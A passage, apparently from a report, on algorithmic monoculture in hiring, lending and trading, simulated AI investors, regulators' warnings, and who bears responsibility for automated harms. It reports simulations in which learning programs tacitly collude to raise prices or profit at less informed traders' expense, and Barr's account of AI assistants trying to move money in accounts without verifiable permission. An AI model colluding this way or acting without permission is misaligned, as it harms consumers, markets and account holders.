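Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 42.5, less than the 44 it would get if both kept their own assessors.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. With separate assessors, the first firm hires the good candidate 60% of the time. When it misses her, the second firm's assessor judges independently and picks her 70% of the time, so one of the firms hires her in 60% + 0.4 × 70% = 88% of cases. With the algorithm, the second firm can only take the next name on the same list. The first firm then hires her in 68% of cases and the second in 17%, for a total of 85%.

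Kleinberg and Raghavan show that an algorithm with this effect always exists if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better on average when its rival is less accurate, because such a rival is more likely to leave the best candidate available.

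The conditions do not always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in a simulation with 15 candidates, sharing was sometimes better. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also gives better results despite the overlap. If the algorithm in the example ranked the good candidate last only 10% of the time, sharing it would raise the total to 90%.

The loss may also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result also fits lending less well than hiring, since a lender can usually make more than one loan. For borrowers, the stronger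 objection to a shared model is that it can lead every lender to reject the same people.

### Keeping a shared model without its worst effect

A shared model is easier to audit. A regulator can test one model more thoroughly than five, and a correction helps the customers of every lender that uses it. This is an advantage if the audit uses information the model lacks. An auditor who checks a credit model against the same incomplete credit files will probably miss the same people the model misses.

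Lenders could also keep the shared model and give refused applicants a second review based on other evidence, such as bank statements. If that review wrongly refused 20% of the good applicants sent to it, and its errors were independent of the model's, the share of good applicants shut out would fall from 10% to 2%.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to lending decisions. If five lenders shared a model and each independently accepted a random 10% of the people it refused, about 41% of those who would have been wrongly refused by all five would get at least one offer. The lenders would also make some bad loans, so they might limit random acceptance to applicants near the cut-off.

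### The losses of August 2007

Similar models can also lead investors to hold the same assets, so that one investor's sales lower the value of the others' holdings. The best-known case is the week of 6 August 2007, studied by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Many quantitative hedge funds used models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive. Because the two halves roughly cancelled out, a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on the funds. Yet several suffered exceptional losses that week, while the S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday.

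Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so they tested a simple strategy of the same type on actual share prices. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund that had borrowed enough to multiply these results by four would have lost about 25% of its money by Thursday evening. If it had kept its positions, it would have been down only about 7% by the end of Friday, but a fund whose lenders made it sell on Thursday would have missed the recovery.

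Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up those they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. If this is right, the losses cascaded only because the funds had similar holdings. The quick recovery fits this explanation better than the idea that the shares had suddenly lost their value. Khandani and Lo acknowledged that their explanation is an inference from prices.

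### An experiment with artificial investors

Newer trading programs can learn their own strategies, and most evidence on how they behave together comes from simulations. In *Ex Machina* (2026), a European Central Bank working paper that does not represent the bank's views, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues replaced human investors with AI in a model of a run on a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. The fund must sell assets at a loss to pay them, so each withdrawal hurts those who stay. With W early withdrawals, an investor who stays gets

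2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 do. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to withdraw, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

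new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

It also tries actions at random, but less and less often over the 500,000 rounds of training. The 30 programs learned to act almost identically, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. In theory this should have made no difference, but the Q-learning programs withdrew at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

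The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. At θ = 0.8, staying yields 1.6 on average if everyone stays. After five consecutive defaults, a program's estimate would fall from 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, and it would start to choose the certain payment of 1. The chance that five given rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but the training was long enough for such runs to matter. A program that has stopped staying seldom corrects its estimate, and its withdrawals also lower the payoff for those that stay. When the researchers let investors recover 0.75 after a default, the programs became much less likely to withdraw.

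The other group consisted of 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a large language model, each with the same instructions. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated average payoffs correctly. But where the best choice depended on the others, the copies disagreed. At θ = 0.55, some predicted that the others would stay, some predicted that they would play safe, and some assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. The instructions gave no reason to prefer one of these assumptions, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change a copy's choice.

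Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ led them all to reason the same way. Each copy assumed that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below a certain level, and total withdrawals were close to the theory's prediction.

These results complicate the usual fear that firms using the same model will act alike. Copies of one language model acted differently, while separately trained Q-learning programs acted alike because they used the same method in the same conditions. A regulator who counted how many firms used each model could therefore misjudge the danger. But no real investor learns from 500,000 runs on the same fund, and the experiment tested only one language model in a game without market prices. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how these programs can fail than of how often they would.

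### Learning to collude without an agreement

Learning programs can also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners at others' expense. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Calvano and others in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs reliably learned to keep prices high, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar result for trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, several programs receive information about an asset's true value. They learn to trade less on it than they would under full competition, so the price takes longer to reflect the information and the programs share a larger profit.

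They do this in two ways. If other trading is light, the programs can tell from the price when one of them has traded too much. The others then trade heavily for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. If other trading is heavy and erratic, the programs can tell little from the price, but one that trades boldly sometimes loses a lot by chance and then avoids bold trades. When all the programs become too cautious in the same way, they earn more than they would by competing. This resembles the hot stove effect that harmed the fund's investors, but here the mistake benefits the programs at the expense of less informed traders.

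Both experiments show that collusion is possible without an agreement, but not that it has happened on a real exchange. Real markets have more competitors, and conditions may change before the programs have time to learn.

### What regulators warn of

Regulators have become more worried about AI trading over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen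 when many agents respond to similar information, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

In a talk summarised by the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall argued that markets would need a mix of trading models to avoid excessive similarity. Individual firms have little reason to provide that mix, since each will prefer the model that performs best, as the firms in the hiring example did.

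In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. But she said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also wants to explore whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

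Simpler machine learning is already widespread in trading. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, reported in 2023 that the country's proprietary trading firms used it in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms. Many of these models only predict prices for a program that follows fixed rules, so the figure does not mean agents were choosing their own strategies.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said that traders who use similar models could react to news all at once, and that self-learning programs could manipulate markets (CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). He was also concerned that agents managing customers' savings could move them as soon as they detected trouble, and that many similar agents could cause a bank run within minutes. If such agents controlled 15% of a bank's deposits and the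 bank had cash for only 10%, the bank could run out of cash before its managers had met.

Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr as saying that large banks already encounter AI assistants trying to make transactions in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. He gave no figures. He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Authentication would stop impostors, but genuine agents withdrawing money in a run on a bank would pass every identity check. Only the technical limits, such as a cap on how much an agent may move in an hour, would slow the run.

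### A market-wide stop for AI

Breeden suggested studying a safeguard that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared it to existing circuit breakers and kill switches. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules.

If the stop applied only to AI programs, it would remove their offers to buy as well as their sales. In the earlier formula for a cascade, a 1% fall triggered $40 million of sales, and $100 million of sales lowered the price by 1%, so k was 0.4. Suppose AI programs make half of those sales and half of the offers to buy. Stopping them cuts the triggered sales to $20 million, but $50 million of sales now lowers the price by 1%, so k is still 0.4. If the programs make three-quarters of the sales and still half of the offers to buy,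 stopping them reduces k to 0.2. If they make only a quarter of the sales, k rises to 0.6 and the stop makes the crash worse.

A regulator would have to know these proportions within seconds, and also which orders came from AI. Anand and colleagues propose that firms disclose the types of AI they use and how they trained them, which would help regulators identify AI orders. They also favour halts that work whatever kind of program is trading. Halting everyone removes the need to identify AI orders, but investors who urgently need cash must also wait. Neither kind of halt would stop agents from withdrawing money from a bank.

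## Whether automated decisions leave no one responsible

If customers' AI agents emptied a bank within minutes, the depositors who could not withdraw their money would ask who was responsible. Each agent would have done what its designers intended, and each customer using one would only have wanted to protect her savings. Some philosophers expect automation to cause more and more harms like this, for which nobody deserves blame. Whether they are right depends partly on what "responsible" means.

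### Causing, deserving blame, explaining and paying

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), gives the example of a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, has to pay compensation and owes the pedestrian an explanation. These four things usually go together in such cases, so people use the word "responsible" for any of them.

A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. He caused the death but does not deserve blame, though the law may still make his insurer pay the family. Most people would be appalled if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, so he seems to owe them an answer even though he did nothing wrong.

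Automated decisions can separate accountability, the duty to explain, from liability, the duty to pay. An insurer that settles a lawsuit over a refused claim may pay without explaining the refusal. A bank may give an applicant accurate reasons for a mistaken refusal but not compensate her.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines upset the usual division of responsibility between a product's maker and its user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. The user has control because he learns from written or implicit instructions what to expect.

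Instructions cannot do this for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that uses traffic patterns in an office tower to learn which floors to serve. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so the wait is not simply a defect.

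The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that automated systems cause, no person had both control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. Therefore no one is to blame for these harms.
5. But someone ought to be.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

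### Choosing an unpredictable tool

The lift's maker could not foresee this particular wait, but it could foresee that some passengers would wait too long. Similarly, a lender may know that its model wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten, even if it cannot say which ones. The lender also chose the model and the threshold. Not knowing which applicants will be wrongly refused does not excuse the lender, just as not knowing whom he will hit does not excuse a man who speeds through a village.

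Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He replies that a statistic about how often lifts work well does not rule out a particular error, so it cannot settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the lender did not choose to refuse this applicant wrongly. But the applicant can still blame the lender for taking the risk if the risk was unreasonable, for example because a better model was available or because the lender offered no way to correct mistakes.

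Matthias also thinks that some tasks are too complex for machines with fixed programs. This may be true of planetary rovers, but lenders can use a scorecard whose points anyone can read. Many of the systems that caused trouble in insurance and trading did not learn. Cigna's PxDx compared claims with a list of codes, and Knight Capital's Power Peg was old code that the firm could have deleted.

### When nobody looked

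People often fail to foresee a harm because they did not try to. A drunk driver may have little control when he crashes, but he deserves blame because he chose to drink and then drive. By the same reasoning, Chicago's police could hardly excuse themselves by saying they did not know how their risk score worked, because they had used it for years without obtaining the model.

An insurer can also benefit from not recording how often its staff override a model, or what happens to those who do, because this makes it harder to prove that it punished them. Without these records, it looks as if nobody was responsible, when someone was but can't be identified.

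*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Better records would help if nobody can trace a decision, but they would not help a claims reviewer who lacks the authority to change one.

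Matthias's argument therefore applies only to harms that even a careful institution with good records could not have foreseen. Such harms probably occur, especially when several firms' programs interact, but poor records and unread warnings explain many of the failures described so far.

### Whether an organisation can be to blame

The argument overlooks organisations, which may be responsible even when no individual person is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it can form judgements about its options and control what it does. One of their reasons is that an organisation's decision can differ from what every member thinks.

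Suppose three managers decide whether a bank should launch a credit model. The bank's rule is to launch a model only if it is accurate, lawful and well tested, and the managers vote on each condition separately.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Well tested? | Should the bank launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
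| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the bank's rule |

The bank launches the model although all three managers oppose launching it. If the model harms borrowers, each manager can truthfully say that she thought it wasn't ready. The bank has no such excuse, because it adopted the voting procedure and could have changed it. The managers may still deserve some blame if they saw the result and said nothing.

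Critics reply that blaming an organisation achieves little because it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase of Peter Asaro's quoted in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). A fine costs the shareholders money, most of whom knew nothing about the model. But blame can still serve to make a bank behave better, since the bank can respond by replacing its managers and testing its models, even if it is a poor target for blame meant to make the wrongdoer suffer.

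### A wish to punish without a target

Danaher thinks this second purpose will cause trouble. He accepts that the law could compensate victims of autonomous machines, for example by requiring a company to pay even if it was not at fault, or by setting up an insurance fund, but he argues that punishment is a harder problem. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and experiments show that people will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to what the offender deserves. Danaher argues that if machines cause more of the harm, and neither the machines nor their makers deserve punishment, there will be a "retribution gap", in which people look for a culprit who does not exist.

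Danaher holds that people deserve punishment for a harm only if they intended it, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so there could be a retribution gap even when an engineer made an avoidable mistake and should apologise for it. Danaher describes a mismatch between the punishment people want and what they can justly have, but doesn't claim that society must remove it.

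*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind the wish to punish are open to debunking. If so, victims' anger does not show that anyone ought to suffer for the harm. But even if the wish to punish is unjustified, an angry public may still punish a scapegoat.

### Whether someone ought to be to blame

Few people are morally troubled that nobody is to blame for an earthquake, but *Engineering Responsibility in the Age of AI* points out that they feel someone should be responsible for harm from autonomous systems. This reaction makes sense when a company designed the system and profits from it. But companies also build bridges, and Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that a bridge can collapse without anyone being at fault. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their view, society can accept such cases if it keeps failures as rare as technology allows and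 minimises the risk to each person. The philosopher Peter Königs likewise argues that responsibility gaps need not worry us much.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is the question in dispute. This reply is strong for trading agents that learn their own strategies, but weaker for credit scores, which lenders have decades of experience testing. They also argue that responsibility gaps do harm, because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

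In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. He argues that some decisions involve a serious moral loss whatever one chooses, and that leaving them to a machine can spare people the blame. A bail judge may have to risk either releasing someone who then commits a crime or jailing an innocent person who then loses their job, and might be glad to hand over that choice. But somebody still has to choose the score above which the machine recommends jail, so part of the burden moves to that person.

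Other philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gaps will be common if responsibility requires direct control over a machine's behaviour, but rare if supervising the machine is enough. The broader definition gives a supervisor no more power over the machine, so it could make her responsible for errors she had no means of catching.

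Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that sometimes speeds up when the fog briefly clears, and Dan fitted tyres with less grip to save fuel. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash. Both owe the victims an answer, as do any testers and regulators who contributed.

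The answer may be as short as "I did my best and failed for reasons beyond my control", which resembles what the lorry driver owes the child's parents. It would fill a gap in accountability but not a gap in blame, because everyone who answers might be innocent. Ten such answers from ten contributors would also be of little use to a refused borrower unless one of the contributors could reverse the refusal.

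Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own view is that several things can be missing at once, and they distinguish four gaps.

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another, like a loan officer who doesn't know why the system recommended a refusal.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private vendor keeps its model secret.
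- An active responsibility gap exists when those who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

These gaps in responsibility can exist without machine learning. When a government replaces its caseworkers' judgement with software, the discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public seldom sees. If several agencies then pass the same data along, a person with an error in her file may not know which agency to ask about it.

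### Many hands and the nearest worker

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, noting that teams and companies build software together and often combine it with code from elsewhere. She also warned that people use the computer itself as a scapegoat.

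Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The blamed person, however, protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on misleading instruments that others had designed.

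Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American safety investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some blame. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

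When many people contribute to an automated decision, one worker can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. If a dozen managers and engineers each contributed a little, the worker who pressed the last button is the easiest to identify. An investigator can guard against this by comparing how much blame each person receives with how much she knew and could have changed.

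### How people assign blame in experiments

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and people to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned more of the duties that go with the task to people. The results do not show that a machine can deserve blame, since people may also get angry with objects that don't deserve it, such as a printer. Blaming a program has no effect on it and may divert attention from its owner.

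When a person and a machine share control, the person can get more of the blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about imaginary fatal crashes. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the driver or the car. If both made errors, they put less of the blame on the car. This supports Elish's idea, but only for cases where the person also made a mistake.

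An AI system's advice can affect how people judge the professional who receives it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

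However, following a machine's advice does not always protect a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice about a treatment. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

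These participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would. Still, if people judge claims reviewers as they judged the radiologists, a reviewer who wrongly overrules a model risks more blame than one who makes the same mistake by following it. That would give reviewers a reason to follow the model even when they doubt it. An employer could reduce this pressure by telling staff, and anyone who later reviews their decisions, how often the model is wrong.

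### Four cases

An employer might punish a claims reviewer for departing from a model's projection, as the plaintiffs allege happened with nH Predict. If she then ends a patient's cover too early, she helps to cause the harm. She deserves some blame if she knows that the patient is still ill, but less than if she were free to decide. The managers who set the target have control and can easily foresee that some patients will need longer than projected, so there is no gap in blame. But the reviewer could become a crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to the managers, if the company tells the patient that a clinician made the decision.

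An officer who stops a driver because of a federal tip has more control. He can end the stop after a minute or search the car for an hour, and he is responsible for that choice. The agency that wrote the travel pattern is responsible for how many innocent drivers the pattern flags. If the tip was reasonable and the stop short, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the driver's delay, just as nobody deserves blame for a witness's honest mistake. The gap here is in public accountability, and it arises when the officer leaves the tip out of his report.

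When a firm runs faulty code, as Knight Capital did, many people share responsibility. The technician who missed a server, the staff who did not read the emails and the managers who did not require a second check each made a fairly ordinary mistake, so none of them deserves blame for the whole loss. But the firm could have required the check, and its earlier mishap with test data gave it more reason to, so it is to blame as an organisation.

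Responsibility is hardest to assign when a market crashes even though every program worked as designed. Suppose that 20 firms run similar selling programs. Each 1% fall in the price triggers a further fall of k%, and each program adds 0.04 to k. With one firm, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04%. With all 20, k is 0.8 and the price falls 5%. A firm that tested its program alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

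It is also unclear how to divide the blame among the 20 firms, though each can be said to have caused part of the crash. If any one firm had been absent, k would have been 0.76 and the fall about 4.2%, so each firm made a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. Twenty such differences add up to almost 17 points, more than three times the whole fall.

If no firm could have known what programs the others were running, a gap in blame remains, and no organisation above the firms decided to sell. Only exchanges and regulators can see most of the market, so they have a duty to look for dangerous combinations of programs and prepare trading halts. They may not deserve blame for the first crash of a new kind. But after the 2010 crash, they and the trading firms knew that programs could amplify one another's sales, so they would find it much harder to claim that they could not have foreseen a similar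 crash.

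## How the law assigns responsibility among institutions, vendors and individuals

The law can hold someone liable for a harm without deciding who is to blame for it. Under fault-based liability, a claimant has to prove that the defendant was at least careless. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the defendant's product or activity caused a kind of harm the law covers. Regulators can also punish an institution for weak controls, even if nobody can show a loss. The rules differ so much between sectors that a software fault can cost a broker millions when a police force would pay nothing for a similar mistake.

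### Trading firms answer for their programs

Knight Capital paid its fine under Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's market-access rule. The rule requires a broker to keep the checks on orders under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The requirement applies even when a customer's program sends the order through the broker's connection. The broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to make the checks and is not trading for its own account, the National Law Review reports.

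A broker may buy its risk software from a vendor but remains responsible for it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that did not understand how a vendor's controls worked or let an exchange set their limits. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the firm's controls comply, as the compliance-software company DFIN (2026) notes.

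To prove a breach, the SEC has to show that the broker's controls were not reasonably designed. It does not need to show that the broker meant harm or that an investor lost money. The rule is therefore stricter than an ordinary negligence claim, but a broker whose sensible controls fail once has not necessarily broken it.

Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II directive has put similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. Its technical rules make a firm "fully responsible" for meeting them even when it buys the software or outsources the work.

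Britain also holds senior managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban her if it proves that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

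In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. In 2018 TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready. The regime deals with the problem of many hands by requiring the firm to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong. It may also encourage managers to collect paperwork that proves they were careful without taking more care.

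### Why other sectors have not copied the trading rule

This approach suits trading because every order reaches the exchange through a firm the regulator can identify, and leaves a record of when it was sent. Other brokers also want the rule, because a faulty program at one firm can hurt them all.

A lender that wrongly refuses a borrower does not endanger other lenders, and the borrower may never learn of the mistake. An insurer may even save money by wrongly refusing a claim. These differences help explain why the rule has not spread, but they hardly justify leaving customers with less protection.

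A better justification is that errors in lending are harder to define. An order to sell $444 billion of shares is obviously a mistake, while refusing an applicant with a 12% risk of default may be sensible even if she would have repaid. But this does not excuse an institution that used the wrong person's data or had its staff sign refusals without reading them. The trading approach could also be extended to lending, since a British bank's senior managers can already be held responsible for its credit models.

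The trading rules also do little for victims. Investors who sold shares too cheaply during Citigroup's mistaken sale received no part of the £61 million in fines. They would have had to bring a separate claim, and would have struggled to show that Citigroup owed them a duty.

### Claims against insurers and lenders

A customer who sues an insurer for breach of contract must prove that the insurer made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused her a loss. The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on a promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions. If UnitedHealth had promised only to pay for necessary care, they would have to argue about whether each patient needed the care.

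Most American states also let customers sue an insurer for bad faith. The test varies, but customers generally have to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing or delaying payment. In some states they must also show that the insurer knew this or recklessly ignored it. Customers who win can recover more than the unpaid claim, sometimes including punitive damages. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, by lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, argues that software designed to optimise payouts may strengthen such claims, and advises policyholders to demand the data used to train it. A model that predicts the lowest offer a customer will accept would be much better evidence of bad faith than one that predicts the fair cost of a repair.

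Many patients cannot use this route because federal law generally prevents people insured through a private employer from claiming bad-faith damages under state law. A patient in this position who wins may recover little beyond the treatment she should have had. An insurer that expects to pay only what it already owed has little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

An insurer or lender keeps its duties to customers when it outsources, because the customer's contract is with that company and the law places the duties on it. A lender that buys a score must still tell an applicant why it refused her. The lender can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but vendors often limit their liability by contract. If a lender owes borrowers $5 million because of a faulty model and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $200,000, the lender bears the other $4.8 million. Lenders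 therefore have a strong reason to test a model before using it.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, existing law applies to decisions made with AI, and regulators expect insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI, check their vendors and seek the right to audit them. Because the bulletin only explains what regulators expect under existing law, it gives customers no new right to sue.

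California went further with a 2024 law, SB 1120. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's AI tool must consider the patient's own medical history instead of relying only on group data. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws. These laws specify who must decide, but state regulators have to check that this person actually does. They also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal law displaces most state rules, so SB 1120 would not have helped the UnitedHealth patients.

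### Claims against the police

An American who believes that local police violated her constitutional rights can sue the officer under Section 1983, a federal statute. The officer has qualified immunity unless the right was clearly established, which usually means that a reasonable officer would have known from earlier court decisions that the conduct was illegal. This is a serious obstacle when the software is new, because there may be no earlier decision about an officer who relied on a similar score.

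Cities do not have this immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the claimant must prove that an official policy or custom caused the violation. If she blames poor training, she must show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Software may make a policy easier to prove, since a department's decision to buy a tool and tell officers to act on its output is a policy. She must still prove that the policy led to an unconstitutional search or arrest.

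Robert Williams sued Detroit after police wrongly arrested him in 2020 based on a facial-recognition match. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to bar arrests based solely on such matches. Because the case was settled, it does not establish how a court would have ruled.

Federal agents are harder to sue than local officers. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a claim for damages against a Border Patrol agent accused of using excessive force. A driver stopped because of a suspicious travel pattern may therefore be able to sue the deputy who searched his car, but probably not the federal analyst who flagged his route. The driver can sometimes sue the federal government under a separate statute, but that statute has many exceptions.

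In Britain, South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges took the force to court after they scanned him in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and the force's assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate. The force had also broken its duty under equality law, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

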